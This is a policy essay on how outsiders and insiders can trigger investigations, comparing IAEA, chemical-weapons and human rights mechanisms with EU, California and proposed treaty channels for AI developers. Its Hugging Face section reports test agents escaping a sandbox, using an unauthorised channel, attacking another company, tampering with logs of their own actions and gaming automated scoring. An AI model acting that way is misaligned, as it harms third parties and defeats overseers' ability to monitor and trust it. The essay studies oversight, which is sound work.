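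The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes how the agency gathers outside information. Analysts read scientific papers, patents, trade data and company websites, and buy satellite images from about 20 suppliers. The agency also accepts "third party information", which is information about a state volunteered by another state, an organisation or an individual. Such information is a very small part of what the agency receives, and some has turned out not to be credible. A 2025 IAEA report to member states still cites the 2014 document.

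A person who sends information has no right to an investigation or even an answer. The agency's staff decide whether the information is relevant and, if it is, normally begin by asking the state to explain. If the explanation is inadequate, they can request a **special inspection**, which may include places the state has not declared. The state has to agree to the access, but the agency's Board of Governors can declare the access urgent and essential. If the state still refuses, the Board can report it to the UN Security Council.

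North Korea tested this power in 1993. It had declared that it separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990. Samples from its Yongbyon complex suggested that it had separated plutonium several times and might be hiding more of it. The United States supplied satellite photographs of two sites that appeared to store nuclear waste, and the waste could have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made. The agency's head, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection in February, but the government refused, calling one of the sites military. The Board saw the photographs and demanded access. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had accepted inspections.

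The Board referred the matter to the Security Council in April. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the Yongbyon complex, but the agency never carried out its special inspection of the two sites. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

The photographs came from a hostile government and could not have justified the demand alone, but they carried weight because the agency's own samples had already contradicted North Korea's declaration. The agency was right to insist, but it had no way to force entry. It has not made a similar demand of an unwilling state since. Instead, it has relied on negotiated access and on a 1997 protocol that gives it wider access in states that accept it.

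### An exile group's disclosure about Iran

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group that wants to overthrow the Iranian government, revealed at a press conference in Washington that Iran had two secret nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak. The group was the political wing of an armed movement that the United States then listed as a terrorist organisation. Many people suspect that an intelligence service gave it the information, but the group denies this.

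The source was a very poor witness by ordinary standards, but its claim was easy to test. Satellite images showed large buildings under construction, and when the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, visited Natanz in February 2003, he saw a plant for enriching uranium. Iran argued, reasonably, that it did not yet have to declare the plant, because its arrangements with the agency required this only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But the visits led to further questions, and the agency soon established that Iran had clearly breached its obligations by failing to report imported uranium and years of experiments with nuclear material.

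The same group has since made claims that did not hold up. In 2015 it announced that Iran was running a secret enrichment site near Tehran, but independent analysts quickly found that a photograph offered as evidence came from the website of a company selling safes. Even though the group was right about Natanz, the agency should use a source's record to decide how quickly to check a claim, not whether to believe it.

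### The danger of planted evidence

Governments and exile groups have reasons to give an inspection agency false information. In *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov*, Berdennikov (2014) criticised the agency's growing use of third-party information. He contrasted it with an earlier period, when member states could trust that decisions rested on good technical sense and science. Russia had political reasons for this criticism, but false information is a real danger. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States gave the agency letters that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Agency staff compared the signatures, letterheads and names of officials with genuine ones and soon found that the letters were forgeries.

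The agency protects itself mainly by treating an outside claim as a reason to look for its own evidence. In a statement quoted by Crisis Group, Yukiya Amano, the agency's head until 2019, said that it "does not take any information at face value". Its specialists consider who the source is, whether the technical details make sense and whether they fit the agency's other information. Then they question the state and, if necessary, inspect.

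In September 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly accused Iran of storing nuclear material in a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. The International Atomic Energy Agency took samples there the following February and found particles of processed uranium that Iran could not credibly explain. This finding did not depend on trusting Israel, a highly partisan source on Iran. But the public accusation also gave Iran five months to empty the building before the agency took samples.

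This method works best for claims about places and materials, and much less well for documents about past research, when there may be no building left to sample. Since 2005 the agency has questioned Iran about papers, mostly from foreign intelligence services, that appear to describe work on a warhead. Iran has called them forgeries and complained that it could not see the originals. The agency had reason to take the papers seriously, because they came from several countries and matched some of its own findings. But sources who fear exposure often forbid the agency to share what they provide, so the accused state has to answer evidence it cannot examine, much as Nepal had to answer a percentage from interviews it had not seen.

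### What outsiders add, and what it costs

Letting outsiders start a case carries most of the risk of political abuse, while letting them supply evidence carries much less. The IAEA accepts evidence from anyone, and its own staff decide whether to pursue it. It learned of Natanz this way, when no member state had made the site public. But the agency also spends time on poor leads and is open to the accusation that it works for foreign spies. The people who take risks to inform it get nothing in return, not even confirmation that anyone has read their letter.

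The Aarhus committee also lets the public start cases, which has given it a steady supply of them and a detailed body of law. This probably loses it some support among governments, which have to defend themselves against any resident with a grievance. Governments seem to tolerate this because the committee rules mostly on procedures and cannot send inspectors anywhere. No government has agreed to let members of the public order searches of military bases.

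The unions and employers that report to the ILO have members and a reputation to protect, so they are less likely than a stranger to fabricate a claim. They also vote on what happens next. However, workers in countries without free unions depend on foreigners to speak for them. This worked for Myanmar in 1996, but domestic workers or migrants who have no union could easily go unnoticed.

The chemical weapons treaty lets only states request challenge inspections. This avoids many weak requests, but a well-documented allegation can go uninspected for years because no government wants to take responsibility for the request. Although the treaty's drafters worried about too many inspections, no challenge inspection has taken place so far, and the Council has never needed its power to stop abusive requests. Letting private groups order inspections would be unrealistic, but the OPCW's members could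 let its staff open a preliminary inquiry on outside evidence, without any right of entry, and report whether a challenge inspection was justified. In Sudan's case, the witnesses in Nairobi would then have had an official investigator to talk to, and a government considering a request would have had firmer evidence than newspaper reports.

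## How outsiders and insiders can report AI developers today

No treaty body or international inspectorate monitors frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anyone with evidence against a developer has to take it to a national or regional authority, a court or the press. As of December 2026, the most developed official channels are in the European Union and California.

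### The European Union

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the European Commission's AI Office could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Their developers must assess and reduce those risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

The EU AI Act's closest equivalent to a treaty body is its scientific panel, for which the European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts. Under *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires at least half the members plus one to agree. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons.

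"Reason to suspect" is a low threshold, probably close to the torture convention's "well-founded indications". That seems right for a step that only prompts an assessment. But the panel cannot carry out the assessment itself. The Commission decides whether to use its powers, after informing a board of member states' representatives. The Act gives outsiders no formal right to petition the panel, but a researcher could write to its members, since an alert can include information the panel gathered on its own initiative.

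The Commission's powers go well beyond those of any human rights committee:

- Under article 91 it can demand a developer's safety documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance.
- Under article 92 the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, or appoint outside experts to do so, and can request access to the source code.
- Under article 93 the Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

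A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its answer before imposing the fine.

Companies that build products on someone else's model, known as downstream providers, have their own complaints channel under article 89. The CADE Project's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* lists possible grounds for complaint, including missing technical documentation, poor cybersecurity and, for systemic-risk models, inadequate risk assessment. For instance, a hospital software firm could complain that a developer had not told it enough about a model's limits.

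Members of the public have a separate complaint tool, but it covers only AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. A safety researcher who thinks a developer tests its models carelessly does not clearly fit either channel.

Insiders have a better way to report than outsiders. In late November 2025, the AI Office opened a whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a developer. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. They can write anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. People who write to a treaty committee in Geneva usually hear nothing back, but according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, insiders can use a secure inbox to follow their report's progress and answer questions without giving their names.

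For its first eight months, the tool offered secrecy but no legal protection. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* pointed out that early users risked retaliation from their employers. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act violations. It bans dismissal and other retaliation, and if a whistleblower suffers harm at work after reporting, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason. An engineer in San Francisco can also use the tool, but would probably struggle to enforce these protections against an American employer.

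No qualified alert appears to have become public, and the Commission does not seem to have published how many people have used the whistleblower tool. Enforcement has lasted only four months, so this is weak evidence about how well the alerts or the tool work.

### California, New York and Congress

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. All frontier developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where members of the public can also report these incidents.

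SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the four categories require actual harm, at least bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

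The emergency office mostly collects reports. The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests. As CalMatters (2025) reported, the office can share them with the governor and legislators, possibly with trade secrets removed, and will publish its first summary in 2027.

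SB 53 also protects employees, but only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, and may not use a contract to prevent such reports. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the breach or danger exists. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

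Within weeks of the law taking effect, in February 2026, a watchdog organisation called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without following its own safety framework. OpenAI replied that it was complying with the law. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, so the watchdog, like someone who writes to the torture committee, did not learn whether its allegation was being investigated.

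New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours but uses the same definition of an incident, as does a newer Illinois law, SB 315. New York leaves employee protection to its general labour law, which already covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

There is no federal equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report AI-related lawbreaking, security lapses or serious public dangers to federal officials or Congress, and would stop employers from using confidentiality agreements to remove that protection. Its main advantage over SB 53 is that it would apply whatever the person's job.

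### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped OpenAI's closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products.

OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to look at its own agents, and it publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

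| Who | What they learned | From whom | Whose consent they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | That an AI agent had broken in | Its own systems | Nobody's |
| OpenAI | That its own agents were responsible | Hugging Face's announcement, then its own monitoring | Nobody's |
| The public | That there had been a breach, and later who was behind it | The two companies | Each company chose to publish |
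| METR and Redwood Research | How the agents behaved and why | OpenAI's records and staff | OpenAI's |
| California's attorney general | That OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | OpenAI, during an official investigation | Nobody's in law, but in practice much depended on OpenAI's cooperation |

California's emergency office is not in the table because it received no report under SB 53. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

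Snow may have been right, but the best evidence was not yet public. In July, Arnold and Llerena had thought it uncertain whether the agents had deceived their developer, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. An outside investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported on 26 August that some had. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' dataset had shown clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and some had succeeded on a small scale. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the test's automated scoring rather than the staff. A lawyer could argue either way about whether this counts as deceiving the developer, and the law also requires a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

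### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI requested the investigation reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' work, and took no payment from the company. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

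The transcripts also showed that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, so that they could make cheating look legitimate. Early public accounts had said they broke in to steal the answers. Nobody could have established the agents' main motive using only the evidence available to Hugging Face.

But the terms of access were restrictive. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July and concentrated on the last week, although signs of trouble had appeared in May. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. As a safeguard, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had cut anything important, and they wrote that it had not, except where noted.

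The more serious limit was that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it had investigated the incident or what it planned to fix. They could therefore explain what the agents did but not determine whether the company had ignored warnings, which is often the main question in a human rights inquiry. The children's committee found Chile responsible largely because officials had known about the abuse in its homes and done too little.

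The arrangement produced a detailed public account within seven weeks of the attack, while OpenAI was still working out what had happened, and no public authority matched that. But the next developer could refuse a similar arrangement or offer worse terms. According to The Decoder, METR has since set out what a thorough investigation would need, including the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data.

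The EU's powers over documents and models would provide part of this, but articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act do not mention interviews. Those articles also took effect about three weeks after the attack. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research or development before putting them on the market, so it may not cover the internal prototype that led the attack, even though the target was a real company.

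### California goes to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, which no treaty body can issue. But the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

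Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older and broader than SB 53. The state argues that OpenAI promised close oversight of its experiments while knowingly testing dangerous models in a weak environment. It wants the court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices at issue.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, who replied that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and would keep working with the attorney general.

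The point that every laboratory has the problem is fair when deciding whom to regulate, but it does not answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards. The court has not yet tested that claim. If the case goes forward, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce documents and its staff to testify, and the judge can punish a refusal. This would be the first investigation of the incident that could examine the company's decisions without its permission.

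Outsiders have also gone to court themselves. Four days before Bonta, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites several incidents besides the break-in, including access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law have to show that they lost money or property, which is hard for an organisation whose complaint is mainly about danger to the public.

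### Why insiders talk to the press

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the article, both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back.

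These employees had official channels, at least in theory, but the channels fit their concerns badly. Most incident rules apply after something has gone wrong, and a model that has not yet hurt anyone may break no law. SB 53 protects employees who warn about a catastrophic risk, but only if they hold certain jobs. They may hear nothing after sending a warning, because the attorney general's office does not comment on investigations. By contrast, both companies respond publicly to a news story within a day, and the story reaches legislators at the same time.

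Talking to a reporter is also riskier than reporting to the company or the authorities. SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include journalists. The EU directive protects public disclosure only in certain cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or the public is in imminent danger. An employee who talks to a reporter without legal protection presumably has little faith that reporting through the protected channels will change anything.

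A less critical explanation is that whether to release a powerful model, keep it for internal use or stop training is partly a political question, and employees may reasonably want the public to have a say in it. Mission Local reported that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed an open letter calling for slower development. Such a letter is closer to campaigning than to whistleblowing, but public statements can still reach an investigator. California's complaint quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about an "irreversible loss of control".

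But a newspaper cannot test an unreleased model, and its readers cannot tell how many employees share the fear or what they have seen. The agreement between staff at two rival companies is some evidence, but AI researchers in San Francisco know each other well, so some of them may be repeating the same stories. An authority with access to the models could check, and the Axios report would be a good reason to start.

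### Compared with a treaty body inquiry

| Channel | What it takes to start | What stays confidential | When the accused can reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty body inquiry | Reliable information about grave or systematic violations | Nearly everything until publication | Before the inquiry opens and again on the findings |
| EU scientific panel alert | Reason to suspect a concrete risk | Trade secrets and other protected information | Before the Commission imposes a fine |
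| EU downstream complaint | A reasoned claim that the developer broke the Act | The same | The same |
| EU whistleblower tool | A suspected breach, reported by someone with a professional connection | The sender's identity | The same |
| SB 53 incident report | Usually death, injury or catastrophic damage | The report itself, except from the governor and legislators | No set procedure; developers write most reports themselves |
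| SB 53 employee disclosure | Reasonable cause to believe there is a breach or a catastrophic danger | Whether an investigation exists | In court, if the attorney general sues |
| Lawsuit by the attorney general | The attorney general's decision to sue | Only what the court seals | Throughout |
| METR's investigation | OpenAI's invitation | Whatever non-public information OpenAI removed | Before publication |

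SB 53 has no equivalent of the torture committee's "systematic" standard, which lets the committee find a pattern across hundreds of cases, none of which it could investigate alone. California's emergency office receives incidents one at a time, and each has to meet the threshold by itself. If OpenAI lost control of its agents 80 times without injuring anyone, it may not have had to report any of those incidents. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, which could reveal a pattern, but they write those summaries themselves.

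The treaty bodies' secrecy is supposed to protect witnesses and encourage governments to cooperate, while the exemption for SB 53 reports mainly protects trade secrets and security. An outsider cannot find out whether a particular SB 53 report exists. Governments under inquiry also have less control over the result than OpenAI had over METR's report. Egypt could object to the torture committee's summary but could not delete anything from it.

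California has begun to revise its rules. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight. OpenAI, which opposed the vetoed bill, now wants SB 53 strengthened, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

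Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report any loss of control, even a harmless one, and that authorities have the power to investigate these reports. A 15-day reporting rule would have added little in the Hugging Face break-in, since OpenAI publicly disclosed it the day after finding the evidence. The rule would have helped more with the dozens of other incidents, and perhaps with the early signs in May. A report then could have prompted someone outside the company to ask questions two months before the attack.

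## Proposals for an international body that could investigate AI developers

No international body can investigate an AI developer, so only a national or regional authority could have questioned OpenAI about those early signs in May. Researchers have proposed several such bodies. The proposals differ mainly over who could trigger an investigation, and they draw far more on nuclear and chemical weapons control than on human rights.

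### Article X of a draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI, has published two versions of a proposed treaty. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters offer it as an illustration and admit that they are not well versed in international law. The second, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), is built around the United States and China.

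Both versions would go well beyond monitoring and ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about four times that amount, so the ban would stop much of what frontier developers do. Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a declared facility that inspectors monitor.

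The web version would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Its article X explains how the agency would act on a report. Employees, contractors, officials, suppliers, researchers and anyone else with material information could write to the agency, anonymously if they wished. They could report a breach of the treaty, such as hidden chips or a secret training run, or any other activity that seriously risked human extinction.

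These people would get much more protection than the human rights committees can offer. Governments would have to prevent retaliation against them and their families, from dismissal to violence, and offer them asylum and safe transit. Confidentiality agreements could not stop them from reporting. Scher and colleagues point to precedents from the Cold War and its aftermath, including a 1992 American law that provided up to 750 visas for former Soviet weapons scientists. But article X does not require the agency to answer the people who write to it, so they might hear as little back as someone who writes to the torture committee.

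An analysis division would combine these reports with intelligence from governments. It could then bring a case to the agency's Executive Council, even if no state had made an accusation. The Council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, who would have no veto over inspections. It could ask for more information, drop the matter or approve a challenge inspection by majority vote.

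Once the Council called for an inspection, the state would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Officials could meanwhile watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The agency could inspect sites in any one country at most 20 times a year, unless a majority of the Council changed the limit.

Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. Article X of their draft instead requires a majority to vote for an inspection, which would be eight of the 15 votes if "a majority" means a majority of all members. The Convention also bars the two states in the dispute from voting, but the draft's articles on the Council and on inspections contain no such rule.

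The majority rule makes frivolous inspections less likely, but it also lets governments block an inspection by abstaining. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for letting the analysis division raise cases. No state has ever requested a chemical weapons inspection, so the easier voting rule there has never led to one.

The accused state would also have to approve the individual inspectors. The agency would keep lists of inspectors each state had already approved, which should prevent most disputes when an inspection is due. A government could still approve only weak or friendly inspectors.

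### The version built around Washington and Beijing

In Scher and colleagues' proposal, the Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and a challenge inspection needs consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, so an insider who reported a secret American or Chinese project could not count on an inspection. The consensus rule might make the agreement easier for both countries to sign, and Scher and colleagues expect each country to rely on its own intelligence services as well.

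The insider also could not count on secrecy. One clause requires the coalition's technical body to protect informants' identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary, but another requires it to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. If an engineer in Shanghai reported a hidden data centre, the Chinese government would apparently be entitled to the report.

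Leaving out the engineer's name would not do much to hide their identity. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies and that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. Only a few of them could give a detailed account of one training run. To protect informants, the drafters could exempt their reports from the sharing rule, but the two governments would then have to trust the technical body's summary of evidence they could not see.

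The same version provides for interviews with researchers but allows each researcher's home state to oversee them "to ensure no misconduct". This oversight would defeat much of the interviews' purpose, because a researcher who knows of a government project is unlikely to describe it in front of that government's officials, just as a prisoner is unlikely to speak freely in front of a guard.

### Safety institutes, an agency and automatic triggers

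*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty that would allow development to continue until a model proved too risky. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would have to examine every model that used more than a certain amount of computing power during its development. If they found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management.

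Outside reports play only a small part in the plan by Scholefield and colleagues. It would require companies to report harm from AI and allow citizens to do so, mainly because evidence of harm would build support for a treaty. An international institution might carry out inspections, since states would trust it more than they trust each other.

The plan's weakness is that an institute may get deep access only to models from its own country. Other countries would then have to accept its results, so the American institute, for example, would judge American companies for everyone. The torture committee bars its members from cases about their own countries. A mixed team from several institutes would come closer to that standard, though companies and security agencies would probably resist it.

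Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI. He would introduce it in stages and leave inspections until last, noting that the International Atomic Energy Agency took thirteen years to agree on its model for inspections. Staff would first compare what companies had promised with what they had published, much as the Midas Project did with OpenAI, which would require no access to the companies.

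An agency doing this could clearly use outside reports, although Belfield does not give them a formal role. To encourage countries to join, he proposes a companion treaty under which countries that make the most advanced AI chips would sell them only to countries that meet the agency's standards. This could work on a country that imports its chips, but it would give the agency little leverage over the United States, whose companies design many of these chips.

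The fifth proposal came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, for which Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre opened its database of arms control agreements. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 mechanisms for checking compliance, from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases, and an institution provided the inspectors in 4.9 per cent. In treaties with more members, an institution provided the inspectors in 47.4 per cent of cases.

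This tenfold difference is a weaker precedent for giving an AI treaty its own inspectors than Andersson Sundén and colleagues think. The percentages fit 18 of 38 mechanisms in the larger treaties and 3 of 61 in the two-party ones, which would mean that more than half of the mechanisms in the larger treaties had no institutional inspectors. The data also cover only what states agreed to, not whether it worked. The researchers' practical argument is better: two states can manage mutual inspections, but a hundred would struggle to coordinate them, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

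They also found that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states did when inspecting each other. So they propose a network to continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit when something looked wrong. An unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, without any state having to accuse another.

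| Proposal | What could start an inspection | Who would decide | Role of outside reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | A state's request or the agency's analysis | A majority of a 15-member council | A main source of evidence |
| Scher and colleagues | The same | The United States and China by consensus, at first | A main source of evidence |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Not specified | Not specified; states enforce the results | Building support for a treaty |
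| Belfield | The agency's own programme | The agency, within what states accept | None set out |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Unusual computing, a state's request or a routine visit | Nobody, if the trigger is automatic | None set out |

Automatic triggers would overcome states' reluctance to request challenge inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute this reluctance to suspects having powerful allies. That can't be the whole explanation, because states have not requested chemical weapons challenge inspections of countries without powerful allies either. An automatic trigger would help in both situations, since no government would have to take responsibility for the accusation.

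But somebody has to decide how sensitive the trigger should be. If it is too sensitive, inspectors will spend their time on ordinary commercial projects, and if it is too lax, a careful cheat will stay just below it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave that decision to later work. A trigger of this kind would also miss dangers that use a normal amount of computing. It probably would not have detected OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, whereas an employee reading the logs could have. Outside reports and remote monitoring are therefore more useful together than either is alone.

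### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the closest thing to a general AI treaty that governments have negotiated. It opened for signature in September 2024. Unlike the proposals above, it is about protecting rights, so it might seem well suited to an inquiry procedure.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI has no committee of independent experts to which outsiders can turn if they distrust the national authority. The states that join will meet in a Conference of the Parties to follow up on how they carry out the convention, and each must have independent oversight at home. People whose rights an AI system has violated must be able to complain to a "competent" authority, which means one in their own country. According to the convention's *Explanatory Report* (Council of Europe, 2024), public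 interest organisations may be able to complain too, if national law allows it.

The convention also covers developers unevenly, because each state declares how it will deal with private companies. According to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The European Union will rely mainly on its AI Act, for companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU.

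The convention does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. That exception might cover a test whose agents break into another company's computers, but this would be open to legal dispute. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defence altogether.

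The Council of Europe's AI convention was not yet in force in October 2026. The database then listed one ratification and 21 signatories, including the United States but not China. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified the convention on 15 May. According to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three.

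### Investigating a company through its state

None of the five proposals is modeled on a human rights committee, but an existing committee might one day ask whether a government did enough to protect people from an AI developer. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal argument that states already have a duty to regulate AI, notes that the bodies monitoring the right to life have begun to consider AI, partly for its benefits, such as help in containing disease outbreaks.

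The Human Rights Committee has the best claim to ask about AI developers because it monitors the main UN treaty on the right to life, but it has no power to open inquiries. The Committee on the Rights of the Child has that power, and its convention also protects life. But the United States has never ratified the convention, and China has not accepted the protocol on inquiries, so the committee could not open an inquiry into either of the countries where most frontier developers work.

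A new treaty could solve the problem of membership, at least on paper, but it would bind states, while the suspect in an investigation would be a company. The Chile inquiry shows how a committee can hold a state responsible for private conduct. The committee held Chile responsible for private children's homes partly because the homes did the state's job, which a company training a commercial model does not do. Its other reason, that officials knew about the danger and did too little, could apply to AI development. An AI inquiry on that ground would have to establish both what the company did and what the government knew.

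Investigating an AI developer is harder than investigating a police force, but the investigators might have more help. A government accused of torture controls the cells, the files and many of the witnesses, whereas a government whose companies are under suspicion may want the truth as much as anyone and may already be investigating, as California is. But if its army or economy depends on a company's models, the government and the company are likely to resist the investigation together.

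An international body could inspect the regulators of AI companies instead of the companies themselves. Belfield compares his proposed agency with one such design, the International AI Organisation that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, which would certify countries. States would restrict trade in AI products with countries that failed certification. This design needs fewer inspectors and resembles a treaty body reviewing a state's report. But the organisation would know only what the regulator knew, and a regulator may not hear of an incident. California's emergency office, for example, received no report of the Hugging Face break-in under the state's AI law. The organisation would therefore need its own channel for reports from outsiders. The EU's AI Act already has four such channels, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

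A company can also spread one project across several countries. Scher and colleagues describe a firm in one country hiring someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Their draft closes the legal gap by making each state responsible for its own part, but an investigator might still need all three governments to cooperate to make sense of the evidence.

### Code, logs and trade secrets

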